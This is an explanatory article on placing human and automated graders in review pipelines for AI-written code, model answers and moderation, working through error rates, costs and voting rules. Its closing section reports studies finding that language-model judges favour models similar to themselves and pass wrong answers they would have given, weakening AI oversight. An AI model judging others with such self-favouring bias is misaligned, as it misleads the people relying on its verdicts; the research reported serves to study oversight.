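# Placing Human and Automated Graders in AI Review Pipelines

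## Review pipelines and the errors graders make

A review pipeline is an arrangement of graders that decides which items an organisation accepts or rejects. The items may be code changes from an AI system, a language model's answers, training examples, or posts on a social network. A grader is any person, model or program that judges an item, either passing it as sound or flagging it as defective. The pipeline's final decision to accept or reject an item can differ from the verdict of any single grader.

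All graders make mistakes, and some are much more expensive than others. The designer of a pipeline has to choose which grader sees which items, in what order, and what happens after each verdict. Good choices depend on how often each grader makes each kind of mistake, how common defects are, and how serious those mistakes are.

### Pipelines in use

Software companies build review pipelines because AI systems produce code faster than people can read it. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that code output per engineer grew 200% in a year. The company runs an automated reviewer on nearly every pull request (a proposed change waiting to be merged into the shared code). Several agents look for bugs in parallel, a verification step filters out false alarms, and the system ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments. According to Anthropic's product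 documentation, *Code Review*, these findings neither approve nor block a change, so a person still decides. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that drew substantive review comments rose from 16% before the system was introduced to 54% afterwards.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests generated entirely by its coding agent, Codex, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. The remaining comments may have been wrong, or right but not worth acting on, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

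Meta lets automated graders accept code changes outright. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which sorts each change by author and source, applies eligibility rules and static heuristics, and scores the risk with a machine-learned model. A language model then reviews the code, and RADAR runs deterministic checks and merges whatever qualifies. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000, about 62%. A bug that gets through every stage of RADAR goes into Meta's code, whereas a person may still find a bug that Anthropic's reviewer misses.

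The automated grader of a model's answers is often another language model. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model marked GPT-4o's answers to legal questions as correct or incorrect, and two of the paper's authors rated the outputs by hand as a check. Such verdicts are added to a tally and have no effect on the individual answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that these tallies feed into capability assessments and release decisions.

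*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, describes a project in which AI screening preceded human expert evaluation on 700 conjectures listed as open in the Erdős Problems database. The project classed 13 conjectures as addressed, five through seemingly new autonomous solutions and eight because a solution already existed in the literature. Since these made up less than 2% of the conjectures, experts working without a screen would have spent nearly all their time on failures.

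In content moderation, graders judge posts. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Reviewers work through queues and can escalate hard cases, or pass them to a later and usually costlier grader. In Meta's *How review teams work*, these later graders are subject-matter experts. Moderation is becoming more automated. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes Meta's plan to adopt AI-first enforcement wherever new models consistently beat its existing systems in testing, while keeping people on decisions such as final appeals over disabled accounts. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025.

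### Two kinds of error and what they cost

A grader can flag a sound item, or it can pass a defective one, which is a miss. Three proportions describe how often this happens:

- Prevalence is the share of defective items among those a grader sees.
- The catch rate is the share of defective items that the grader flags. Statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false-flag rate is the share of sound items that the grader flags, or one minus what statisticians call specificity.

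*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes managers who judge investment projects in the same way. A manager approves a good project with probability $p_1$ and a bad one with probability $p_2$, and tells colleagues only yes or no. The manager's catch rate is $1-p_2$ and the false-flag rate is $1-p_1$. The model requires $p_2 < p_1$, which means only that the manager rejects bad projects more often than good ones.

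In an invented example, an AI system writes 10,000 code changes, of which 500 are defective, so prevalence is 5%. Grader A is an automated reviewer and grader H is a person. Rejecting a sound change costs $20 in wasted work. Missing a defect costs $m$ dollars, where $m$ is close to zero for a throwaway script and large for a payment system.

| | A alone | H alone |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
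| False-flag rate | 10% | 5% |
| Price per change | $0.02 | $10 |
| Defects missed, of 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Sound changes rejected, of 9,500 | 950 | 475 |
| Cost of grading | $200 | $100,000 |
| Total cost, errors included | $19,200 + 100$m$ | $109,500 + 50$m$ |

The two totals cross at $m$ = $1,806. Below that, A alone is cheaper although it misses twice as many defects, because H costs $99,800 more in grading and saves only $9,500 in wrongly rejected code. Above it, H is cheaper, but even at the crossing point either total is just under $200,000, more than the $190,000 it would cost to reject all 10,000 changes unread. Neither grader alone is sensible when misses are that expensive.

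Real prices do not always follow the pattern in the table. Anthropic says an automated review costs $15 to $25 on average, which is more than H charges. Using a single $m$ is also a simplification, since defects in real changes range from trivial to ruinous.

The cost of a false flag depends on what the flag triggers. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment on a developer's code to appear only when it is worth the interruption, and they score a proposed finding by its expected net benefit. If a finding is right with probability $q$, saves an amount $s$ when it is right, costs $v$ in a person's time to check, and does damage $d$ when it is wrong, its score is

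$$qs - v - (1-q)\,d.$$

They accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy tool. For the automated checks used while training a code-writing model, however, they want to catch as many mistakes as possible and can tolerate an over-sensitive grader. The same error rates can therefore be right for one job and wrong for the other.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

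Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. In the example, A is right on 8,950 of 10,000 changes, or 89.5%, and H on 94.75%. A program that passes every change without reading it is right on 95%, so it scores higher than both A and H even though it catches no bad changes.

The same thing happens with real graders. Collot and colleagues compare two on a set of 1,000 labelled responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy. The stricter grader caught 76% of the violations and falsely flagged 15% of the acceptable responses, while the more lenient one caught 57% and falsely flagged 8%. The lenient grader was more accurate, 90% to 85%, but a grader that never flagged anything would have scored 91.7%. The accuracy figures don't show that the stricter grader caught 16 more violations and raised 64 more false flags, which makes it the better choice whenever a missed violation is more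 than four times as bad as a false flag.

Their remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and one minus the false-flag rate. By this measure, A scores 85%, H 92.5% and the pass-everything program 50%. Balanced accuracy carries the same information as Youden's $J$, the catch rate minus the false-flag rate, but $J$ is the natural measure for their purpose, which is comparing how often different models misbehave. Suppose two code-writing models have true defect rates of 5% and 8%. Grader A, with a $J$ of 0.7, would flag 13.5% of the first model's changes and 15.6% of the second's, a gap of 2.1 points instead of the true 3. A grader with a higher $J$ would preserve more of that gap.

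For decisions on individual items, though, balanced accuracy implicitly sets the cost of a miss relative to a false flag. It gives all defective items together the same weight as all sound items together, so with 19 sound changes for every defective one, a miss counts as much as 19 false flags, or $380 in the example. A team whose misses cost $50 or $5,000 would be using the wrong figure. It is safer to keep the two error rates separate and apply the actual costs explicitly.

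Like accuracy, agreement with human graders combines two kinds of error in one number. In *Beyond Case Law*, the language model and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. In 10.8% of cases the model marked an answer wrong that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people marked wrong. If the human verdicts are treated as correct, the model's catch rate was about 97% and its false-flag rate was 15%. It would work well as a screen to stop bad answers, but poorly as the sole judge of which answers to throw away.

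Companies often report accuracy without separating the types of error. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate of 99.2%" for its moderation systems in the first half of 2025. If that is the share of all posts that were handled correctly, a system that removed nothing might score nearly as high, because violations are rare. If it is the share of removals that were correct, it doesn't count the violations that stayed up.

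### How one stage changes the mix for the next

After A has graded the 10,000 changes they lie in two piles. A has passed 8,650, of which 100 are defective, and flagged 1,350, of which 400 are defective. Defects were 5% of the changes on entry; they are now 1.2% of the passed pile and 30% of the flagged pile. Bayes' rule gives the same result from the rates alone. With prevalence $\pi$, catch rate $c$ and false-flag rate $f$,

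$$P(\text{defective} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}, \qquad P(\text{defective} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi (1-c)}{\pi (1-c) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

The calculation is quicker with odds. One defective change enters the pipeline for every 19 sound ones. A flag from A multiplies the odds of a defect by $c/f$ = 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a pass multiplies them by $(1-c)/(1-f)$ = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

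A verdict's value depends on whether it changes a decision. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, states that a committee should accept a project once the approvals it has received make its expected profit positive. Here that means accepting a change when its chance of being defective times $m$ is less than its chance of being sound times $20. With no grading, that holds for $m$ below $380. After a pass from A it holds up to $1,710, and after a flag only up to $47.50. A's verdict therefore determines the decision when $m$ is between $47.50 and $1,710. Above $1,710, even a change that A has passed is too risky to accept without further review.

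The shifted mix also affects how likely the next grader's verdicts are to be right. Suppose A and H err independently, so that a defect A missed is no harder for H to catch than any other. A flag from H then multiplies the odds of a defect by 18. H's flags would be right 88% of the time on the changes A flagged and 17% of the time on the changes A passed, even though H's error rates are the same in both cases. Similarly, Sah points out that a manager who receives projects another manager may already have turned down faces a worse portfolio than the original one and should set a higher bar.

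Precision, the share of flags that are right, falls as prevalence falls. If A graded a stream in which 0.2% of items were defective, roughly the prevalence that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives for violent and graphic content on Facebook, fewer than 2% of its flags would be right. Meta reports an overall precision of about 91% on Facebook, which requires a false-flag rate far below A's 10%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported mistaken removals both as about 1 in 10 removals and as fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all items posted. Both figures are correct, but people whose posts are removed will care about the first. Neither figure covers misses. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on, so a post that no grader flagged never enters the sample.

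### The design questions

All of this concerns judging each item against a standard, where any number may pass. Selecting the best few is a different task. A team that wants the three best answers out of a hundred needs a grader that ranks well near the top, and may not care whether the fortieth is acceptable. Sah and Stiglitz likewise treat choosing the best set of projects as a separate problem from maximising expected profit.

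When A and H are both available to judge changes against a standard, the designer must first decide how to combine their verdicts. The pipeline could accept a change only if both graders pass it, or if either does. The order also matters, because the first grader's verdicts determine how many changes the second has to read. If A goes first, H might review all 10,000 changes, only the 8,650 that A passed, or only the 1,350 that it flagged. If A reports its confidence, the designer can choose a threshold and send H only the cases below it.

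Each of these choices depends on estimates of both graders' catch and false-flag rates, the prevalence at each stage, and how often A and H miss the same defects. These estimates can go out of date. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in the company's content enforcement in the last quarter of 2025.

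## Combining verdicts from several graders

Graders judging the same change will sometimes disagree, so the pipeline needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one decision. In the 1980s, Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the consequences of such rules for fallible managers, and their results carry over to code review.

### Acceptance by k of n graders

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, consider $n$ graders with identical error rates. The organisation accepts an item when at least $k$ of them pass it. If each grader passes a certain kind of item with probability $p$, and they err independently, the organisation accepts that kind of item with probability

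$$h(p) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $j$ graders pass the item. If each grader passes sound items at rate $p_1$ and defective ones at rate $p_2$, the organisation misses a share $h(p_2)$ of the defects and wrongly rejects a share $1-h(p_1)$ of the sound items.

At one extreme, the all-must-pass rule sets $k=n$, so every grader must pass an item and the formula reduces to $p^n$. At the other, the any-may-pass rule sets $k=1$, so a single pass is enough and the formula becomes $1-(1-p)^n$. Economists call the first a hierarchy when the graders work in sequence, because an item moves up a level only if the level below passed it. They call the second a polyarchy, because each unit can accept an item on its own authority. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare a hierarchy to an electrical circuit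 wired in series and a polyarchy to one wired in parallel.

Under all-must-pass, a defect gets through only if every grader misses it, so adding graders reduces misses. But a sound change must also pass every grader, so adding graders increases false rejections. Under any-may-pass, a change needs only one grader's approval, so adding graders reduces false rejections but lets more defects through. For two identical graders that each accept a project with probability $p$, the 1984 paper gives the difference between the two rules' acceptance rates as $2p(1-p)$. This is positive unless $p$ is 0 or 1, so any-may-pass accepts more good projects and more bad ones, except when the graders always accept or always reject one kind.

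Some evidence suggests that real organisations behave this way. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (Csaszar and Eklund, 2026) cites a 2012 test by Csaszar using mutual fund data. Decentralised funds accepted more investments than centralised funds did, rejecting fewer good investments and buying more bad ones.

Rules between the extremes can do better than a single grader on both counts. Suppose the 10,000 changes went to three automated graders, each with A's error rates and each erring independently of the others:

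| Rule | Defects missed, of 500 | Sound changes rejected, of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 100 | 950 |
| 1 pass of 3 needed | 244 | 9.5 |
| 2 passes of 3 needed | 52 | 266 |
| 3 passes of 3 needed | 4 | 2,574.5 |

The majority rule roughly halves the misses and cuts wrongful rejections by almost three quarters, because a wrong decision requires two graders to be wrong about the same change.

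### A and H together

With only A and H available, the choice is between the two extremes. A should go first, because the reverse order produces the same errors but makes H read all 10,000 changes.

Under all-must-pass, H reads the 8,650 changes that A passed. They include 100 defects, of which H catches 90. H also flags an expected 427.5 of the 8,550 sound changes, in addition to the 950 that A already rejected. Under any-may-pass, H reads the 1,350 changes that A flagged. H passes an expected 902.5 of the 950 sound ones but also passes 40 of the 400 defective ones, adding to the 100 defects that A missed.

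| Design | Defects missed | Sound changes rejected | Cost of grading | Total cost, errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H checks what A flags | 140 | 47.5 | $13,700 | $14,650 + 140$m$ |
| A alone | 100 | 950 | $200 | $19,200 + 100$m$ |
| H alone | 50 | 475 | $100,000 | $109,500 + 50$m$ |
| H checks what A passes | 10 | 1,377.5 | $86,700 | $114,250 + 10$m$ |

Comparing each design with A alone shows which is cheapest. Having H read the flagged pile costs $13,500 and saves $18,050 in wrongly rejected code, but lets 40 more defects through. This lowers the total cost when 40$m$ is less than the net saving of $4,550, or $m$ is below about $114. Having H read the passed pile costs $86,500, plus $8,550 for the extra wrongful rejections, and stops 90 defects. This lowers the total cost when $m$ is above about $1,056. When $m$ is between $114 and $1,056, A alone is cheapest, because having H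 read either pile at $10 a change costs more than it saves.

H alone is never the cheapest design. When $m$ is below about $119, H alone costs less than having H check the changes A passes, but A alone costs less still. At $119, A alone costs about $31,000 and H alone costs $115,000. When $m$ is higher, having A reject 1,350 changes before H reviews the rest costs less than using H alone.

Grading is worth doing only if it costs less than accepting or rejecting every change without grading. Accepting them all costs 500$m$, which is cheaper than any of these designs when $m$ is below about $41. Rejecting them all costs $190,000, which is cheaper than having H check A's passes when $m$ exceeds $7,575.

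The thresholds also depend on how common defects are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 changes were defective instead of 500, A alone would be the best of the four designs from $1.25 to about $506. H would find twice as many defects among the passed changes at nearly the same cost, but letting H overturn A's flags would do more harm.

Meta's RADAR, which merges the code changes it judges safe, follows the any-may-pass rule if people review whatever it declines to merge. Meta restricts it to low-risk changes, which suit this rule because a missed defect does relatively little harm. However, no one can say where RADAR's own thresholds lie without knowing its error rates.

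### How many passes to require

With more graders there are more values of $k$ to choose from. In their 1988 paper, Sah and Stiglitz combine prevalence and the stakes in one number,

$$\beta = \frac{(1-\alpha)\, z_2}{\alpha\, z_1},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of good projects, $z_1$ the gain from accepting a good one and $z_2$ the loss from accepting a bad one. For the code changes, $z_1$ is the $20 that a wrongful rejection wastes and $z_2$ is $m$, so $\beta = m/380$. When $\beta$ is 1, accepting everything unread and rejecting everything unread cost the same. A larger $\beta$ means a worse portfolio, either because bad projects are more common or because they do more damage.

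The best $k$ is the smallest number of passes for which

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_2}\right)^{n-k} \ge \beta.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a sound item is than a defective one to receive exactly $k$ passes. With A's error rates, each pass multiplies the ratio by 4.5 and each flag divides it by 8. A change with two passes and one flag has a ratio of 2.53, which is high enough to accept it if $m$ is below $962. A change with one pass and two flags has a ratio of 0.07, which is high enough only if $m$ is below about $27. For three such graders, the majority rule is therefore best when $m$ is between $27 and $962, and above that a change should be accepted only if all three pass it.

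When the portfolio is worse, the best $k$ is larger, or unchanged because $k$ must be a whole number. Raising $k$ rejects more projects, both good and bad, and those rejections are worth more when bad projects are more common or cause larger losses.

The majority rule is optimal when $\beta$ is 1 and graders make both kinds of error equally often, because a pass and a flag are then equally strong evidence in opposite directions. If $\beta$ is at least 1 and graders miss defects at least as often as they falsely flag sound items, the best $k$ is at least a majority. If both conditions are reversed, the best $k$ is at most a majority. If only one is reversed, there is no general answer and the designer has to calculate the best $k$.

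Adding graders raises the best $k$ by less than one per grader. When graders miss defects and falsely flag at the same rate, it rises by one for every two graders added. Grader A misses defects twice as often as it falsely flags, so its passes are weaker evidence than its flags, and a large panel of such graders should require about 58% of them to pass a change. Better graders bring the rule closer to a simple majority, at least when their two error rates are equal, because stronger verdicts reduce the influence of prevalence and stakes.

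For two graders, the 1984 paper gives a simple test. Suppose half the projects are good, a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, and the cost of grading is ignored. Any-may-pass then earns more than all-must-pass if $p_1+p_2<1$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are a grader's chances of passing a good and a bad project. This condition describes strict graders. A second opinion changes the most outcomes when a grader is about as likely to pass an item as to flag it, because $p(1-p)$ is largest at one half. Strict graders pass barely half of the good projects and hardly any bad ones, so a second chance mostly helps good projects. Sah and Stiglitz thought the conditions favouring any-may-pass (polyarchy) were the more plausible ones in an economy. For a code reviewer that passes 90% of sound changes and 20% of defective ones, the sum is 1.1, so two such reviewers should use all-must-pass if the stakes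 are balanced.

### How many graders to pay for

A committee in which every grader judges every change makes the same errors as a sequence with the same acceptance rule, but it costs more. Having both A and H grade all 10,000 changes would cost $100,200 under either rule. In a sequence, H grades only the changes that A's verdict leaves undecided.

The number of gradings saved by grading in sequence depends on the rule. If each grader passes an item with probability $p$, the item goes through an average of $(1-p^n)/(1-p)$ gradings in a hierarchy of $n$ levels, where every grader must pass it, and $(1-(1-p)^n)/p$ in a polyarchy of $n$ units, where any grader may pass it. With three graders who each pass 90% of sound changes, a sound change needs an average of 2.71 gradings in a hierarchy and 1.11 in a polyarchy. Since most changes are sound, the extra gradings in a hierarchy come mainly from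 rereading good code.

Grading in sequence is slower, however. Sah and Stiglitz point out that a hierarchy can accept a project only after every level has reviewed it, while a committee's members can all judge it at the same time. If delay does enough harm, the extra gradings a committee requires may be worthwhile.

They also work out how many graders an organisation should use. A hierarchy should have fewer levels when the portfolio is better or each grading costs more. An extra level can only stop items that passed all the earlier levels, so its value depends on how many bad items remain and how much harm they do. It also has to grade every remaining item, and most of these may be good.

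Suppose a second person, with H's error rates and price but independent mistakes, read the changes that both A and H had passed. This person would read 8,132.5 changes and catch nine of the ten remaining defects, bringing the pipeline's total cost to about $203,700 plus $m$. Rejecting everything costs $190,000, so the third level isn't worth adding at any value of $m$. If people charged $5 a change instead of $10, the third level would be worth adding once $m$ reached about $5,400.

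In a polyarchy, the best number of units also falls as the price per grading rises, but it increases as the portfolio improves. An additional unit can only rescue items that the others rejected, which is more valuable when more of those items are good. So the two forms need opposite adjustments when prevalence changes. If a new model writes fewer defective changes, a team that requires every change to pass several reviewers should consider dropping one, while a team that gives flagged changes a second review might add a third.

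For committees, a higher price per grader reduces both the best size and the best $k$, and the size falls by more.

### Mixed structures

The majority vote in the table above reduced both kinds of error at once. Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, showed that enough unreliable relays, properly arranged, form a circuit in which both kinds of error are as rare as desired. A relay is an electrically operated switch, and an unreliable one sometimes stays open when it should close or closes when it should stay open.

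Drăgoi, Cowell and colleagues describe replacing a single relay with a network of identical ones in *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* Two relays in series conduct only if both close, like graders under an all-must-pass rule, while two in parallel conduct if either closes, as under an any-may-pass rule. A designer can combine these pairs into larger networks, then replace every relay in a network with a copy of the whole network, and repeat.

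The same construction works for graders. Take four with A's error rates and put them in two pairs. A pair passes a change only if both members do, and the pipeline accepts the change if either pair passes it. If one grader passes an item with probability $p$, the pipeline accepts it with probability

$$1-(1-p^2)^2.$$

Combining four graders this way raises the probability of passing a sound change from 0.9 to 0.964 and lowers the probability of passing a defective one from 0.2 to 0.078. Misses fall from 100 to 39, and wrongful rejections fall from 950 to 343. Replacing each of the four graders with another group of four, for 16 in all, leaves about 6 misses and 48 wrongful rejections. Each repetition moves pass probabilities above 0.618 closer to 1 and those below it closer to 0, so the errors keep shrinking. Graders whose pass rates for sound and defective changes are both above or both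 below 0.618 would need a different arrangement.

*Brick-wall lattice paths and applications* (2018) gives the general formula for the probability that a network of $n$ independent relays conducts:

$$h(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{n} N_k\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

$N_k$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ relays that complete the circuit when only those relays are closed. Sah and Stiglitz's formula is the special case in which the circuit is complete exactly when at least a required number of graders pass the item, regardless of which graders they are.

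Comparing the two formulas shows a weakness in the paired design. Four graders can form six pairs, but only two of those pairs complete the circuit, so the pipeline accepts a third of the changes that receive two passes and rejects the rest. If the graders are equally good, those changes are all equally likely to be defective, so the design in effect chooses among them at random. For any given $m$, a plain vote that requires either two or three passes out of four will do at least as well. A review pipeline can use such a vote because, unlike a relay circuit, it can count passes.

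Sah and Stiglitz similarly conclude that Moore and Shannon's theorem makes perfect decisions possible in the limit because it allows infinitely many components, and that simpler structures can reach the same limit. In an ordinary committee, both kinds of error approach zero as $n$ grows, provided the required share of passes $k/n$ lies between $p_2$ and $p_1$. This works even with very poor graders, as long as they pass sound items more often than defective ones, but it takes many more of them. Because grading is costly, Sah and Stiglitz argue that no organisation should aim for zero errors.

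A designer with a fixed number of graders wants the most reliable way to combine their verdicts. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) analyse the full range of structures between hierarchy and polyarchy. They prove how to build the most reliable structure for a given number of decision-makers and apply the method to a bank.

If each grading costs money, the pipeline should also be able to stop early. Koh (2005), in *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, works out when to stop if graders are equally skilled and every grading costs the same. After each verdict, the organisation counts the passes so far. It accepts the project if the count is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the count is below a lower one, and otherwise asks another grader. A higher price brings the thresholds closer together,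 so grading stops sooner.

Koh finds that a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is optimal only under stringent conditions. A long hierarchy has the problem that one late flag overrides every earlier pass. Suppose a change passes three independent graders with A's error rates and a fourth flags it. The odds are still about 216 to 1 that the change is sound, so rejecting it makes sense only if $m$ is above roughly $4,300, but an all-must-pass chain rejects it whatever the value of $m$.

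Sah and Stiglitz suggested that simple structures might be common because they hold up well when circumstances change. Koh's result does not refute this, because it concerns whether a hierarchy remains the *best* structure, and a hierarchy can stop being the best while still being good. A designer who is unsure of the prevalence may reasonably accept a small loss for a rule that is easy to run. The result also does not rule out a pure form for A and H, since H costs 500 times as much as A and there is no supply of identical graders.

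### Graders who differ

The formula for $k$ of $n$ graders assumes that they all have the same error rates. If two unequal graders err independently, their probabilities multiply. A passes 20% of defective changes and H passes 10%, so both pass 2% of them, and at least one passes $1 - 0.8 \times 0.9$, or 28%. These rates give the 10 and 140 misses found earlier. In larger groups of unequal graders, giving more weight to the votes of more accurate graders works better than a plain count of passes.

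Csaszar and Eklund extend this to graders whose error rates vary from item to item. They describe each grader by a screening function, which gives the probability that the grader passes an item of value $x$. The function rises gradually with $x$ for a reviewer who nearly always stops a ruinous bug but often lets a trivial one through, and steeply around zero for one who can tell slightly good changes from slightly bad ones.

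They derive these functions from the graders' preferences. Each grader has a utility $u(x)$ for accepting an item, adds random noise to it, and passes the item if the result is positive. With their noise distribution, $u$ is the log odds that the grader passes the item. They combine the two graders' probabilities under a given rule, then find the utility function of a single person who would make the same choices as the pair.

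Under all-must-pass, that function stays close to whichever grader's utility is lower at each value of $x$, and under any-may-pass it stays close to whichever is higher, so it is not an average of the two. In one of their examples, the two members have utilities $5+x$ and $-5+3x$ and consider a gamble that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. The pair treats the gamble as equivalent to a certain loss of 2.5 under all-must-pass and to a certain gain of 4.4 under any-may-pass.

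In code review, the more sceptical grader largely decides each case under all-must-pass. If an automated grader is good at finding security flaws and a person is good at finding design mistakes, the pipeline benefits from both. It also rejects any sound change that either of them tends to flag. When both are inclined to flag, the pair is stricter than either member. Grader A passes a defective change 20% of the time and grader H 10% of the time, but both pass it only 2% of the time.

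### Fixed rates, one-bit verdicts and independence

All the totals for A and H assume that a grader's error rates stay the same wherever the grader is placed. Sah and Stiglitz defend this assumption for a grader who receives a simple good-or-bad signal about each project. If the signal is right more than half the time for both good and bad projects, reporting it honestly is the best strategy on a committee of any size, whatever the other members do. The argument is weaker for graders who can change their own standard. A person who knows that A has already passed a change may read it less carefully, in which case H's catch rate on the changes A passed would be below 90% and the $1,056 threshold would be too low.

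The model also reduces everything a grader has learned to one bit. Sah and Stiglitz chose this because complete communication is difficult or impossible, and it suits a manager who either approves a project or doesn't. But it discards a lot of information when the grader is a program that could report its confidence, or a person who could write that the code looks fine apart from one file.

The independence of the graders' errors matters most. Three independent graders with A's error rates would cost $600 to run. A majority vote would bring the total cost to $5,920 plus 52$m$, and requiring all three to pass a change would bring it to $52,090 plus 4$m$. For any value of $m$, one of these is cheaper than every design in the earlier table that uses H, so a team relying on these figures would stop paying people to review code. But if the three graders were copies of one model and made identical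 mistakes, the vote would miss 100 defects and reject 950 sound changes, the same as A alone, and would cost three times as much to run.

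## When graders make the same mistakes

Three copies of one model are an extreme case, but any two graders may tend to miss the same defects. A bug that depends on a file outside the change, or on a requirement nobody wrote down, is hard for a program to detect and may be just as hard for a person. The totals for A and H, like Sah and Stiglitz's formulas, assume that graders miss defects independently.

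### The value of a second check

Suppose one grader misses a share $a$ of defects and another misses a share $b$. If they err independently, both miss a share $ab$. Otherwise the result depends on the correlation $r$ between their misses, which is positive when a defect that gets past one grader is more likely than average to get past the other. By definition, $r$ is the excess of the joint miss rate over $ab$, divided by the two standard deviations, $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and $\sqrt{b(1-b)}$. Rearranging gives

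$$P(\text{both miss}) = ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

A misses 20% of defects and H misses 10%, so the square root is 0.12. At $r$ = 0.3, the joint miss rate rises from 2% to 5.6%. It can't exceed H's own miss rate of 10%, which it reaches when A misses everything H misses. At that point $r$ is only 0.67, because A also misses defects that H catches.

The conditional catch rate is the share of the defects missed by earlier graders that a later grader flags. It determines how much H adds when H checks what A passes:

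| Overlap of misses | Defects missed by both | H's conditional catch rate | H's check beats A alone when $m$ is above | Rejecting everything beats H's check when $m$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($r$ = 0) | 10 | 90% | $1,056 | $7,575 |
| Partial ($r$ = 0.3) | 28 | 72% | $1,320 | $2,705 |
| A misses all that H misses ($r$ = 0.67) | 50 | 50% | $1,901 | $1,515 |

In every row, H catches 90% of all defects, and adding H's check costs $95,050 more than A alone in grading and wrongly rejected code, if false flags stay independent. Only the number of A's misses that H catches changes. In the bottom row, adding H's check is no cheaper than using A alone until $m$ reaches $1,901, and by then rejecting all 10,000 changes unread is cheaper than either, so H's check is never the best choice. In this example, the same is true whenever H catches less than about 56% of A's misses.

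Shared misses have the opposite effect when H reads the changes A flagged. H can add a miss only by passing a defect that A caught, which happens less often when the two miss the same defects. The pipeline's misses fall from 140 to 122 at $r$ = 0.3, and to 100 with complete overlap. Shared false flags are the risk in this design. If false flags also correlate at 0.3, H confirms about 234 of A's 950 false flags instead of 47.5, and the net saving from the second look drops from $4,550 to about $820.

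There is less evidence about shared false flags than about shared errors in general. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) examined the reasons five models gave for their verdicts on code and found that the same four complaints dominated for all of them: logic errors, boundary errors, misread specifications and requirements the model had added. The models make similar kinds of mistake, but this doesn't show that they reject the same correct code.

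### Choosing a second grader

Dividing the joint miss rate by $a$ and subtracting from one gives the second grader's conditional catch rate:

$$1 - b - r\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)(1-a)}{a}}.$$

The last term grows as $a$ shrinks, so a given correlation does more harm when the first grader has a low miss rate. If both graders have the same miss rate, the expression reduces to $(1-a)(1-r)$.

A grader's overall catch rate can therefore be a poor guide to its value as a second check. Suppose a team is choosing between two graders to read the changes A passed, and both have the same price and false-flag rate. The first catches 85% of all defects but only 40% of A's misses. The second catches 75% of all defects and 65% of A's misses. Of every 100 defects A misses, the first candidate also misses 60, while the second misses 35. The second is better at every value of $m$, and at $m$ = $2,000 it would be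 worth paying $5.78 more per change for it.

The ranking reverses if the second grader reads A's flags instead. Of the 400 defects A flagged, the 85% grader wrongly passes 15 and the 75% grader wrongly passes 90. A team should choose its second grader based on which set of items that grader will read.

### Shared errors among language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, against 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found the same pattern. When GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a hard science question wrong, they gave the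 same wrong answer 50% to 71% of the time, against 27% to 38% by chance, though each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 questions.

These percentages measure how similar two models' mistakes are when both err. They are not values of $r$, which depends on how often both models err on the same item. If the verdict can only be pass or flag, there is only one way to be wrong about an item, so a pipeline needs to know how often both models err together.

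Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy, since two good models will agree often simply by both being right. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case a Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a larger Llama model at 67%, although the Llama model was the more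 accurate of the two on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues describe the mechanism: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given that answer itself.

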